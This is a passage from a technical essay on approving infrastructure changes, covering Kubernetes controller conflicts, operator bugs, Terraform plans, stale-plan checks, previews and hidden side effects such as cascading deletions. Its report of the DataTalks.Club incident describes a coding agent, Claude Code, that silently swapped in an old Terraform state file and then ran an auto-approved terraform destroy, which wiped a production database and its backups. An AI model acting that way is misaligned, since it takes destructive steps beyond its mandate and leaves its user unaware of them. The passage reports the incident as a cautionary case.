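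The harm depends on the timing. Kubernetes' autoscaler runs every 15 seconds by default. With Argo CD's five-second delay, the cluster's target is eight copies for about five seconds, then three for about ten, and the cycle repeats. If a new copy takes half a minute to start, the five extra copies never serve a customer. With Flux's ten-minute interval, the website runs well on eight copies for several minutes, then loses five of them at once and is short of capacity until replacements have started.

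Both programs are working correctly. They have incompatible targets, though, and no state of the cluster satisfies both, so the number never settles.

The simplest remedy is to leave the number of copies out of the description, so that the controller has no number to enforce. But if an engineer deletes the line before the autoscaler has first written to the field, Kubernetes can fall back to its default of one copy.

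A second remedy is an ignore rule, which in Flux lists fields to leave out of the comparison. The Flux documentation uses the number of copies as an example. The rule should name the objects it applies to, because otherwise it covers every object in the group.

Ignore rules depend on field ownership, the API server's record of which program set which field. When Flux applies the object for some other reason, it checks this record for each ignored field. If another program owns the field through the same kind of request that Flux uses, Flux drops the field from its request and gives up ownership. If Flux is the only program that owns the field this way, it copies the current value from the cluster, 8 in this case, and sends it back unchanged.

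With an ignore rule, the reviewer may be reading a number that has no effect. If the file still contains `replicas: 3`, a pull request that changes it to 5 appears to change capacity but may do nothing. It would be better to remove the number and review the autoscaler's limits, for example a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 12. The reviewer then approves a range, which is what the shop wants to enforce.

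Some conflicts arise within a single controller, where no ignore rule will help. In *Anvil*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) report finding one in the official controller for RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. The controller could give the same name to network objects belonging to two separate RabbitMQ clusters. Two reviewers could each approve a sensible description, and the controller would then keep rewriting the shared object to match one description and then the other.

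### Whether the loop reaches the approved state

A desired state is worth approving only if the controller can bring it about. Researchers who have tested controllers have found many cases in which they fail to do so, but writers on Kubernetes often assume that they will succeed. *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025), for instance, describes controllers as idempotent and self-healing, and states that missed events or transient failures "cannot derail adaptation".

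Sometimes the description itself is faulty. Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015), in *Rehearsal*, studied the problems that can arise because Puppet leaves the order of some steps open. One of their examples requires the Go compiler to be present and Perl to be absent. On the Linux version in the example, Go needs Perl, so no state satisfies the description and *T*(*d*) is empty. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go reinstalls it, and if Puppet installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Puppet reports no error in either case.

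Specifying the order does not help. Suppose the author adds a rule that Puppet must handle Perl first, and a machine starts with both packages. Puppet checks what is installed before it makes any changes. It removes Perl, which also removes Go, and does not reinstall Go because Go was present when it checked. On the next run it finds neither package and installs Go, which brings back Perl. The machine keeps alternating between having both packages and having neither, and every run appears to succeed.

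Shambaugh and colleagues built a tool that translates a Puppet configuration into small programs of file operations, then uses a logic solver to check whether running them in every permitted order gives the same result. They tried it on 13 configurations from public collections. Six had ordering faults, including one that nobody had reported before. Several of the six lacked a rule to install a package before writing its settings file. The sample is small and excludes configurations that run arbitrary commands, so six in thirteen is not a good estimate of the fault rate for Puppet as a whole. The faults would be hard for a reviewer to spot because the mistake is a missing line.

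In other cases, the description is fine but the controller is faulty. Much of the research concerns Kubernetes operators, which are controller programs written to manage a particular application, such as a database. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers.

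Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built *Acto* to test whether operators reach the states that users ask for. The tool submits a valid description, waits for the system to settle, and compares the result with the description. It then submits another description, so each test starts where the last one ended. It also applies the same description to a fresh system. An operator that converges to a single result should reach the same end state in both cases, so a difference shows that the result depends on where the operator started.

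The tool found 56 new bugs in 11 popular operators, with at least one in each. Developers had confirmed 42 and fixed 30 when the paper appeared. In 32 cases, the system failed to reach the desired state and neither the operator nor the application reported an error, so a reviewer who relied on error messages would have missed the failure. Another ten bugs left the operator unable to recover from a bad state. Some operators wait for the system to become stable before they accept a new description, so they can't apply one that would repair an unstable system. By August 2024, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2024) had raised the total to more than 80.

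Most of the original 56 bugs did not appear when the test began from a newly installed system. This gives some support to Traugott and Brown's argument that a test validates a change only under the conditions tested. They used the argument to favour approving commands, but it also applies to desired states. A description that works on a fresh test cluster may fail on a production cluster after two years of edits.

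The tool also found 630 settings for which a correctly formatted value, such as a request for resources that the cluster does not have, could put the application into an error state. The operator accepts such a value and tries to apply it, so the reviewer may be the last safeguard against it.

Because bugs that a testing tool finds might be rare in practice, Gu (2026), in *Reliable Cloud System Management*, examined 412 reported and fixed failures in 13 operators. In 215 of them, the fault was in how the operator dealt with something outside itself, most often the application it managed. Of these 215 failures, 62.3% caused data loss or a full or partial outage, and 8.4% affected only the operator.

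In one case, a software operator for the messaging system Kafka compared a desired timeout of 1000, stored as a number, with a current timeout of "1000", stored as text. It treated them as different, so it rewrote the setting and restarted Kafka every two minutes. The approved value was correct and already in place, but the repeated attempts to enforce it caused an outage. An engineer who ran a command to set the timeout would have restarted Kafka once.

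Another operator had trouble with failover, in which a standby copy of a PostgreSQL database takes over as the main one. Its developers discovered three conditions for a safe failover, each after a separate failure. One failure lost data because the operator promoted a copy that had fallen behind. A reviewer could not have learned of that risk from a description of the desired state, because it specifies a working database and leaves the choice of copy to the operator.

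Gu's figures do not show how often an approved change goes wrong, because nobody counted the changes that succeeded. The sample also favours failures that users noticed, so silent ones are probably more common than it suggests. Gu's OAT, a newer tool that also crashes parts of the managed application and delays its network traffic, found 86 new bugs in six mature operators. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers leave the cluster in an inconsistent state. Many remain unresolved, and maintainers have often rejected proposed fixes because they would slow the system down or break compatibility.

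### What a proof of convergence covers

Sun and colleagues took a different approach and wrote controllers that they could prove correct. They needed a precise statement of what a controller should do, and they expressed it as a formula:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

The square means "from now on, always" and the diamond means "now or at some later time". So for every description *d*, if *d* becomes and remains the desired state, the system will eventually match *d* and continue to match it from then on. This is close to the earlier definition of convergence, but adds the condition that people stop changing the description.

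They proved the property for three Kubernetes controllers, which took about two and a half person-months each. In later tests, 854 deliberate crashes revealed no bugs, and 993 functional tests revealed one, which came from an incomplete assumption about how the managed application behaves. During the proof work, they also found a crash-related bug in an existing, widely used controller that extensive testing with Sieve had missed.

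This is impressive, but the guarantee is narrower than a reviewer might hope. It sets no time limit, assumes that faults eventually stop, and does not rule out conflicts with other controllers that the proof leaves out. It also covers only the final state, so a controller could satisfy the formula and still take the shop offline before reaching it.

Sun and colleagues had to prove separately that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of copies, because doing so can lose data. Their first safeguard rejected any edit that lowered the number, but this was not enough. If someone deleted a description with five copies and created a new one with three before Kubernetes had cleared away the old cluster's objects, the controller could take over those objects and shrink them from five copies to three. A reviewer would have had no reason to object, because no edit had lowered the number.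 Sun and colleagues fixed the bug by making the controller wait for the clean-up to finish.

Clean-up also contributed to a much larger automation failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how Amazon's cloud business lost the network address of its DynamoDB database service in one region on the night of 19 October 2025. One program regularly writes plans that list the addresses customers should use, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but was then unusually delayed while another copy applied a much newer plan. The delayed copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with the old one. The other copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service and left the system in a state that the automation could not repair.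 Engineers finished restoring the addresses by hand at 2:25 in the morning, more than two and a half hours after the failure began. Programs wrote, checked and applied all the plans, so no human approval was at issue. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault.

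## Approving a computed list of changes

In the DynamoDB failure, a program applied a plan to a system that had changed since the plan was made. The same can happen after a person approves a computed list of changes.

Terraform is the main example. Its users write configuration files that describe the servers, databases and networks they want, much as they would for a Kubernetes controller, but Terraform acts only when somebody runs it.

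### How Terraform computes a plan

The shop may have forty servers in its cloud account, and the description of a "search" server in a Terraform configuration does not identify which one it refers to. Terraform therefore keeps a state file, which links each name in the configuration to the identifier of a real object and records that object's last known attributes. Terraform communicates with each cloud service through plugins called providers.

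HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, from the company that makes Terraform, describes the core of the process as reading, comparing and proposing. A complete run goes like this:

1. Terraform reads the configuration and the state file.
2. The providers look up every object in the state file, and Terraform updates its record of them. This step is called refreshing.
3. Terraform compares the refreshed record with the configuration.
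4. It works out an order for the changes. If a firewall rule refers to a new server's address, the server has to come first.
5. It prints the creations, updates, replacements and deletions.
6. It waits for someone to approve them.
7. It makes the changes and records the results in the state file.

Refreshing covers only the objects in the state file. If a colleague has added a fourth web server in the cloud provider's web console, Terraform does not detect it, and a plan to go from three servers to five still creates two.

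Refreshing can miss details even for the objects it covers. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a design document for provider developers, calls it a best effort. Some attributes can be written but not read back, and a cloud service may have new features that the provider cannot query. The starting state *s*₀ of a computed plan is therefore an approximation. An engineer can also turn refreshing off to save time, and Terraform then plans from the state it last recorded.

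### Reading a plan

Suppose an engineer at the shop edits the configuration to add a fourth web server, let it reach the orders database, and move the search server to another data centre. The engineer also removes the lines that describe an old disk. A shortened, invented plan for this edit might look like this:

```
  # server.web[3] will be created
  + resource "server" "web" {
      + size       = "large"
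      + ip_address = (known after apply)
    }

  # firewall.orders will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "firewall" "orders" {
      ~ allowed_addresses = [
            # (3 unchanged elements hidden)
          + (known after apply),
        ]
    }

  # server.search must be replaced
-/+ resource "server" "search" {
      ~ data_centre = "north" -> "south" # forces replacement
      ~ ip_address  = "10.0.1.12" -> (known after apply)
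    }

  # disk.old_photos will be destroyed
  - resource "disk" "old_photos" {
      - size_gb = 500 -> null
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

A plus sign marks an object to be created, a tilde one to be updated, and a minus sign one to be deleted. The fourth web server has the number 3 because Terraform counts from zero. The combined sign `-/+` marks a replacement. Terraform will destroy the old search server before it builds the new one, so search will be down in between. The last line counts a replacement twice, once as an addition and once as a deletion. The two objects "to destroy" are therefore the old search server and the disk, and a reviewer should find both in the list before approving.

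The pull request for the same edit would show a changed word and some missing lines. The plan shows that applying the edit would destroy a server and a disk, which is the main reason to review the plan as well as the edit.

A Terraform plan does not show the order of the changes, and by default Terraform carries out up to ten at once. The plan also leaves out unchanged attributes and prints "(sensitive value)" in place of a password.

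A Terraform plan may also leave out changes that people have made outside Terraform. Terraform began to list these in version 0.15.4, but the lists were long. According to *New Feature*, a support page from HashiCorp's parent company, IBM, versions since 1.2 mention an outside change only if it relates to something in the proposed plan. *How does the remote state file get used*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, adds that applying the plan still writes the unmentioned changes into the state file. If someone has altered a setting that the configuration does not specify, the reviewer can approve a plan and never learn that Terraform has recorded the new value as the baseline.

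A program can check a plan more easily than a command. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform exports a plan in a structured format that lists the actions for every object. A replacement appears as a "delete" followed by a "create", with the reason. The shop could use this format to require a second approval for any plan that deletes a database. A similar rule for shell commands would miss `make clean`, because its delete commands are in another file.

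### What the approval fixes

The reviewer in the example approves a firewall rule before one of the addresses it will let in is known. The cloud provider assigns the new server's address only when it creates the server. Terraform marks such values "known after apply".

Terraform handles values that are unknown before the change by planning twice. The first plan is the list that the reviewer reads. After approval, when Terraform reaches an object whose missing inputs have become available, it plans that object again before changing it. Every value known in the first plan must be the same in the second, but an unknown value may become anything of the right type. The provider then makes the change and returns the finished object, in which every value known in the second plan must be unchanged.

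This can be written compactly. For an attribute *a*, let *V*₀(*a*) be the set of values that the approved plan allows, *V*₁(*a*) the set that the second plan allows, and *v*(*a*) the value at the end. Terraform requires

*v*(*a*) ∈ *V*₁(*a*) ⊆ *V*₀(*a*)

For a known value, the set has one member, so *V*₀(size) = {"large"}. If the value is unknown, the set contains every value of its type. For example, if the provider treats an address as a string, *V*₀(ip_address) contains every possible string, and the approval formally covers all of them.

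A reviewer can often narrow down an unknown value by reading the configuration. For example, if a firewall rule refers to a new web server for its address, the address will be that server's. This is harder when the value comes from a lookup that Terraform postpones until it is applying the changes, because the reviewer has to trust whatever the lookup will return.

Terraform is stricter about creating and destroying objects than about their details. Cloud Posse's *Error: Values Cannot Be Determined Until Apply*, from a consultancy that publishes reusable Terraform code, explains that a plan can include an unknown address but not an unknown number of servers. Planning fails if the number depends on a value that will exist only later, even when a person could see that every possible value leads to the same number. Users find the error frustrating, but it prevents plans that leave the number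 of servers unspecified.

Terraform also stops with an error if the second planning would turn an update into a replacement. A provider that cannot yet determine whether an object needs replacing should therefore plan to replace it, so some plans list a replacement that proves unnecessary.

Plans can overstate updates as well. In an example from HashiCorp, the plan lists two updates, one of which depends on a postponed lookup. The lookup returns the same value as before, so Terraform makes only the other update. For a production system, overstating changes is better than understating them, but a reviewer who has seen many planned replacements that never happened may take the next one less seriously.

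This protection has gaps. HashiCorp's design document exempts providers built with its original development kit from some of the errors. The check on the finished object runs after the provider has acted, so it can report a wrong result but not prevent it. The check also relies on what the provider returns, so a provider that misreports the object can pass.

An error during the second planning can also occur after Terraform has made other changes from the same plan. The system is then in a state that nobody approved, as it was when the shop's disk filled up halfway through moving its orders. Recovery is simpler here because Terraform has recorded the changes it completed, so nobody has to work out which steps are safe to repeat. The engineer asks for a new plan, which lists the remaining changes, and the reviewer approves it.

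### When Terraform rejects an old plan

An engineer at a terminal can run a single command that prints the plan, waits for a "yes" and then applies it. An organisation that wants a second person's approval usually needs more time, so it saves the plan to a file. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform does not ask for confirmation when given a saved plan, because it treats passing the file as the approval.

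Terraform therefore cannot check whether anybody has read the plan. The surrounding automation has to ensure that somebody has, and that it passes Terraform the plan they read rather than a later one. Because the plan is a file, the shop could use a fingerprint for this, much as Google does for its programs. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends allowing only one plan at a time to await approval.

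A saved Terraform plan file contains the configuration, the state that Terraform planned from and the input variables. It can also contain passwords in plain text, so the team has to protect it. Terraform reports an error if someone has upgraded Terraform or a provider since planning. It does not check that the credentials used for planning and applying belong to the same cloud account.

Before applying a saved plan, Terraform checks whether the state file has changed since the plan was made. Every state file has a lineage, a random identifier that Terraform chooses when it creates the file, and a serial number, which goes up each time Terraform saves a changed version. A saved plan contains a copy of both. Suppose two engineers save plans from the same state and the first applies hers. The serial number goes up, and *Terraform state schema* explains that Terraform will then reject the second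 engineer's plan as stale. If the lineage differs, the plan belongs to another state file, and Terraform rejects it with a different error.

The check sometimes rejects a plan that would still have been correct. According to *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, even an operation that alters only Terraform's records, such as importing an existing server, makes older plans stale. A user in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* reported the error after another run that had changed nothing. Someone replied that such a run should not produce a new version of the state, which left the error unexplained.

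These rejections cause delays, but a more serious problem is that the check misses changes that people or programs make outside Terraform. It compares two versions of Terraform's own records, which those changes do not alter. In HashiCorp's source code, Terraform refreshes its records and computes a plan during application only if it has not received a saved plan. With a saved plan, it starts making the listed changes without checking the real objects again.

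Suppose the shop approves the example plan at four o'clock and applies it at six. At five, an engineer discovers that an intruder controls one of the three existing web servers and uses the cloud provider's console to remove that server's address from the firewall rule. The state file has not changed, so Terraform accepts the plan. The approved rule still lists all three old addresses along with the new one. If Terraform's provider plugin sends the complete list to the cloud service, the firewall will allow the intruder's server again.

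A plan computed at six would have shown two additions to the rule, and a reviewer might have asked about the second. The shop can reduce the risk by applying plans soon after approval and by stopping people from changing the same objects outside Terraform. But banning outside changes would also stop engineers from using the console in an emergency, as the engineer at five o'clock needed to do.

### The plan in the pull request

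Many teams apply a different plan from the one their reviewers read. When an engineer opens a pull request, an automated job computes a plan and adds it to the discussion. HashiCorp calls this a speculative plan because Terraform will never apply it. After the merge, Terraform computes a new plan from the main branch.

According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, a new commit on the main branch starts a run in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service. The run normally waits for someone to confirm the new plan, but if the team has turned on auto-apply, Terraform carries out the plan immediately.

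| Arrangement | Last plan that a person reads | If the system changes after that |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the saved plan | The plan that Terraform carries out | Terraform rejects the plan if the state file has changed, but misses changes made elsewhere |
| New plan after the merge, with confirmation | The new plan | The same risk, usually over a shorter time |
| New plan after the merge, applied automatically | The plan in the pull request | Terraform can make changes that nobody has reviewed |

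Suppose a plan in a pull request shows one new web server. Before the merge, an engineer doubles the size of the database by hand for a busy weekend. The plan computed after the merge adds the server but also halves the database, because the configuration still has the old size. If Terraform applies this plan automatically, it makes a database change that the reviewer never approved. HashiCorp warns about this in its guide to automation, and advises teams to prevent changes outside the automated process and to approve runs promptly.

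Saved plans avoid this surprise but slow down a busy team. If ten plans based on the same state are waiting, applying one that changes something makes the other nine stale. A team that recomputes all the waiting plans each time it applies one will compute 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 more. Recomputing only the next plan in line takes nine, but then each review has to wait until the previous plan has been applied. HCP Terraform automatically discards a saved plan once it is stale, and never applies one without confirmation, even when auto-apply is on.

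For a small team, or for a database whose loss would be unacceptable, applying the saved plan is probably worth the delay. A larger team can get most of the benefit by having someone confirm the plan that Terraform computes after the merge, provided that person reads it rather than relying on having seen a similar one in the pull request.

### Previews in Kubernetes

Kubernetes also has a preview, but it covers less. An engineer can mark a request to the API server as a dry run. The server then processes the request and returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. `kubectl diff` uses this to show how the object would differ from the one in the cluster.

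Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains why an older kind of dry run, done on the engineer's own machine, was not enough. The server fills in default values and merges the edit with the existing object, sometimes with surprising results for lists. It may also call webhooks, outside programs that can check or alter a request. A company might use one to add a logging program to every application. The engineer's machine cannot reliably reproduce these steps, whereas a dry run on the server goes through every stage except storage.

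Some values in the dry run will still differ from those the real request produces. Kubernetes' API documentation lists random identifiers, times, server-assigned network addresses, and any field that a webhook or similar program sets. If a webhook has side effects and nobody has declared it safe for dry runs, the server rejects the dry run and the engineer gets no preview.

A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permissions as the real change, so a program that only prepares previews must hold credentials that would let it make the changes. With Terraform, an organisation can often compute a plan using read-only credentials and keep the stronger ones for applying it.

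The largest omission is what happens after the server stores a change. A dry run stores nothing, so the controllers never react. A dry run of the shop's release of version 2.5 shows one changed line, but not the controllers shutting down copies of version 2.4 or the new copies crashing as they start. In the earlier notation, it previews the desired state *d* as the server will record it, but none of the steps *r* that follow.

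Nothing ties the later request to the preview either. A client can add such a link for a single object, because each object has a version that changes with every stored edit. If the client sends a complete new copy of the object with an outdated version, the server rejects it. This catches changes that Terraform's serial number would miss, since every edit to a Kubernetes object passes through the API server. But patches, which alter only part of an object, do not need to include the version. And if controllers update an object often, an approval that took an hour would probably be out of date most of the time.

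Argo CD shows a similar difference for everything in an application, which a person can read before starting a sync by hand. Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* describes two current methods. The default compares the live object, the desired object and the last applied configuration. The other has the API server do a dry run and compares the result with the live object, which gives a better prediction. To save time, it skips the dry run for new objects, so a webhook can't reject one until the sync. It also leaves out changes made by webhooks unless someone configures it to include them.

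Other gaps arise when one change depends on another. If an edit adds both a new type of object and an object of that type, the server can't check the object until the type exists. Argo CD's *Sync Options* says that Argo CD skips the dry run for the object in that case. Argo CD also provides ignore rules for fields that other programs set, and these rules remove those fields from the difference.

The diff on the screen is close to a speculative plan. If the cluster changes before the sync, the sync can have a different effect from the one the reviewer read.

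### A plan computed from the wrong records

A plan can follow correctly from its inputs and still be wrong about the production system. One HashiCorp tutorial demonstrates this by changing the region setting from the eastern to the western United States. Terraform looks for the existing server in the new region, does not find it, and reports it as deleted. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes a similar error, in which Terraform proposes to create existing objects again because the provider's credentials lack permission to read them.

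A missing state file is worse, because Terraform then has no record of any existing resources. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how a missing state file led to the loss of the course platform of DataTalks.Club, his online community for people who work with data. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

On the evening of Thursday 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He had added the new site to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

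Grigorev let the agent run both the plan and apply steps. Then he saw that Terraform was creating a long list of objects, most of which already existed. He asked the agent why, and it explained that Terraform had no record of any existing objects. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

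Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete them with Amazon's command-line tool, which does not use the state file. While it worked, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder, including the old state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of objects. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing.

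The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the objects and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. The command deletes every resource recorded in the state file. It would have removed the duplicates if it had used the file Terraform wrote that evening, but it used the file from the old computer and removed the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers.

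The automated backups were deleted along with the database, which Grigorev had not expected. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see in his own account. They restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Reviewing the first plan would have prevented all of this, because there would have been no duplicates to clean up. The long list of resources to create was a warning, but Grigorev noticed it only after Terraform had begun creating them.

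It is less certain that he would have caught the second mistake. `terraform destroy` normally prints its list of deletions and waits for a "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, this command ran with automatic approval. The list would have included a database and a network, but he was expecting to delete duplicates, and duplicates made from the same configuration have the same names in Terraform as the originals. He would have had to notice that the list was too long for a run he had cancelled partway, or check the identifiers of the real objects.

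The lineage check would probably have helped only if the plan was older than the swap. Terraform had started a new state file with a new lineage that evening. If Grigorev had saved and approved a plan to destroy the duplicates before the agent swapped the files, Terraform should have rejected that plan afterwards. But a plan computed after the swap would have matched the old file. Terraform's command for uploading a state file also rejects a file with a different lineage, according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. By Grigorev's account, though, the agent replaced the file directly, which bypasses that check.

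Grigorev now reviews every plan himself, and his agents no longer run Terraform commands. He has turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and moved the state file to shared storage, so changing computers no longer leaves Terraform with an empty record.

The last of these matters as much as the reviews, because a reviewer reads the plan but usually doesn't see the state file behind it. A team can make this dependence easier to check by printing a header above each plan with the cloud account and region, the state file's location and lineage, and the real identifier of every object that Terraform will delete.

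## Side effects that each form hides from the reviewer

A reviewer can miss a side effect even when the records are correct and the request is up to date, because the form of the request leaves it out. Desired states, computed plans and commands each leave out different effects, as one ordinary change shows.

### Turning on encryption for a database

The shop keeps its orders in a database on Amazon's RDS service, and an auditor asks for encrypted storage. In the description of the desired state, the edit is one line:

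```
- storage_encrypted = false
+ storage_encrypted = true
```

This looks like flipping a switch. But AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* explains that RDS can encrypt a database only at the moment of creation. To satisfy the new line, Terraform has to build a second database and remove the first. A shortened, invented plan would look like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
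-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (41 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The plan shows that the database will be replaced, but not that the new one will be empty. The reviewer has to know that Terraform builds it from the description, which does not contain the orders. Whether a copy of the orders survives depends partly on `skip_final_snapshot`. If this attribute is true, Terraform deletes the old database without taking a final snapshot (a copy of the database at that moment). The attribute has not changed, so it is probably among the 41 that the plan hides.

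In the forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance` when trying to add `storage_encrypted`*, a user added that attribute to an existing database, with `skip_final_snapshot` set to true, and Terraform planned to destroy the database. It stopped because the user had also set a guard called `prevent_destroy`. A reply traced the replacement to a mark in the source code of Terraform's AWS provider. The documentation might not have helped, because OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of it, labels several attributes "Forces new resource" but not this one. The reference for CloudFormation, Amazon's own counterpart to Terraform, lists the attribute as requiring replacement and warns that users will lose the data if they don't take a snapshot first.

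As commands, the change is much longer. Fugue's *RDS instances should be encrypted (AWS-managed or customer-managed KMS CMKs)* gives the commands for the middle steps of a list like this:

1. Stop the order program.
2. Take a snapshot of the database.
3. Make an encrypted copy of the snapshot.
4. Restore the copy as a new database.
5. Point the order program to the new database and start it.
6. Delete the old database.

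Step 3 is needed because RDS cannot take an encrypted snapshot of an unencrypted database. Only this version shows how the orders reach the new database, and a reviewer can easily ask the engineer to delay step 6 by a week.

A reviewer who reads the commands can still miss a data loss. If the engineer forgets step 1, every order that arrives after the snapshot goes only into the old database. If three orders arrive each minute and forty minutes pass between steps 2 and 5, step 6 would delete 120 orders.

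The shop could stay open by using Amazon's migration service to copy new orders across, but AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* notes that the service does not automatically transfer sequences, the counters that PostgreSQL uses to number new rows. The commands contain no reference to these counters. Suppose the counter stood at 100,000 in the snapshot and the service then copied 120 later orders. The next customer's order would get the number 100,001, which another order already has, and the database would normally reject the new order.

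An engineer can also combine the two forms by making the encrypted copy with commands and then adding the copy's identifier to the CloudFormation template, the file that describes the desired state. CloudFormation builds the replacement database from that copy, and the database inherits the copy's encryption. AWS tells users to leave out the encryption setting in this case, so the safe edit lacks the line the auditor asked for.

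### Deleting something by leaving it out

The effect of removing an object's lines from a desired state depends on the tool. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform destroys any object that is in its state file but not in the configuration, and leaves alone objects that were never in the state file. An object's absence from the configuration can therefore mean either that it must not exist or that Terraform should leave it alone, and the configuration does not show which.

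Argo CD has a more cautious default. Its automated sync does not delete objects that are no longer in the repository, which its documentation describes as a safety mechanism. Users can enable this deletion, called pruning, for a manual sync or for automated syncs.

Suppose an engineer removes the lines that describe an old administration page with a security hole, and the reviewer approves the change. Argo CD leaves the page online by default, but would delete it within minutes if automatic pruning were on. If the engineer had removed the lines by accident, the default would have kept the page online. The pull request looks the same in all these cases, so the reviewer needs to know the pruning setting.

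Even with automatic pruning on, Argo CD will not remove all of an application's remaining objects unless someone has allowed the application to be empty. This catches a mistake that empties the whole description, such as a wrong directory name, but would not catch one that removes 59 of 60 objects.

A Terraform plan lists the omitted objects as due to be destroyed, but applying it may not delete them all. Some cloud services don't let programs delete certain objects. HashiCorp's *Plan Modification* shows provider developers how to warn that "destroying" such an object only removes Terraform's record of it. The shop may then keep paying for an object Terraform no longer tracks.

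### One removal that renumbers the rest

Terraform's `count` setting can create several similar objects from a list. Terraform identifies each object by its position, starting from zero, as HashiCorp's *count reference* explains. Suppose the shop makes four disks from the list "invoices, photos, receipts, reports". If an engineer deletes "invoices", every later name moves up one position.

| Position | Name before | Name after | If Terraform can rename a disk | If a new name forces replacement |
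|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | invoices | photos | Renames it | Destroys it and creates another |
| 1 | photos | receipts | Renames it | Destroys it and creates another |
| 2 | receipts | reports | Renames it | Destroys it and creates another |
| 3 | reports | none | Destroys it | Destroys it |
| Plan summary | | | 0 to add, 3 to change, 1 to destroy | 3 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy |

With replacement, the shop loses the contents of all four disks. Renaming destroys only one disk, but it is the wrong one. The shop loses its reports and keeps the invoices it wanted to delete, on a disk now called "photos".

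Removing the item at position *k* from a list of *n* shifts *n* − 1 − *k* objects and destroys the last one. In HashiCorp's five-item example, removing the middle item (*k* = 2) causes two changes and one deletion. Removing the last item shifts nothing, so a team that only shortens its lists from the end will not notice the problem.

HashiCorp recommends `for_each`, which identifies each object by a key such as its name. Removing "invoices" then destroys only the invoices disk. Switching an existing list to `for_each` changes every disk's identifier in Terraform, so the next plan will replace all four disks unless the engineer records which old identifier corresponds to which new one.

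The edit removes the same word from the list under either setting, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request has to check how the rest of the configuration uses the list to see which disks the edit affects. The plan names every affected disk. Commands don't have this problem if they name the disk to delete.

### An outage between two good states

An edit to the desired state shows the reviewer the system's state before and after the change. Both states can be safe even when the system cannot get from one to the other without an outage.

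Suppose the shop changes the password that its website uses to log in to the orders database. The password is set in both the website and the database, and logins work only when the two match. A tool that changes one setting at a time leaves them mismatched until it changes the other, whichever it changes first.

The engineer can avoid this by asking for approval of three smaller edits, each applied before the next. The first adds another database account with the new password. The second switches the website to that account, and the third removes the old account. The website can log in throughout, even if its servers switch over one at a time. But a reviewer is unlikely to ask for the three edits when the original pull request shows just one password replacing another.

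A sequence of commands shows the order, so a reviewer can see what is missing between "stop" and "start". A Terraform plan shows the order only within a replacement, where Terraform destroys the old resource first by default. When CloudFormation replaces a database, it creates the new one first, points other resources to it, and then deletes the old one, so a reviewer used to one tool could easily misjudge the other.

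Terraform users can reverse the order with `create_before_destroy`. HashiCorp leaves it off by default because many cloud objects need unique names, so the old and new ones cannot exist together. Turning it on for a web server makes Terraform apply the same order to any network the server depends on, although nobody edited the network's description. Terraform also stops running any clean-up script that an engineer attached to the server's destruction.

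Creating the new database first would keep a database running throughout the encryption edit, but the edit would still be unsafe because the database in use after the switch would be empty.

### Deletions that take other things with them

Deleting a Kubernetes namespace also deletes everything inside it. The description of a namespace can be four lines long and contain little more than its name. If pruning is on, removing those four lines could therefore delete dozens of applications. Deleting a custom resource definition, which adds a new type of object to a cluster, likewise deletes every object of that type in every namespace.

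Deleting a Kubernetes namespace also deletes the objects in it, but neither the edit to the desired state, the command, nor the computed plan reliably shows this. The edit is four lines long, and `kubectl delete namespace trial` names only the namespace. A computed plan lists only what its tool manages, so a Terraform plan can show "1 to destroy" even if other teams have put their applications in the namespace.

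Deleting a database can also delete its backups. When CloudFormation deletes or replaces an RDS database during an update, it deletes all of the automatic snapshots but keeps manual ones. According to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation, Terraform's provider also removes automatic backups by default when it deletes a database. Grigorev's course platform lost its automatic backups in much this way. This side effect is particularly bad, since a reviewer may have accepted the risk of a change because the database had backups.

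Once the shop has encrypted its databases, disabling the key affects every database that uses it, but the request to disable the key doesn't list them. If backups are on, RDS normally stops such a database two hours after it detects that the key is unavailable. The shop then has seven days to enable the key and restart the database. But RDS cannot stop a database with read replicas (copies that answer queries to spread the load), so that database goes directly into a state from which the shop can recover only by restoring a snapshot or backup.

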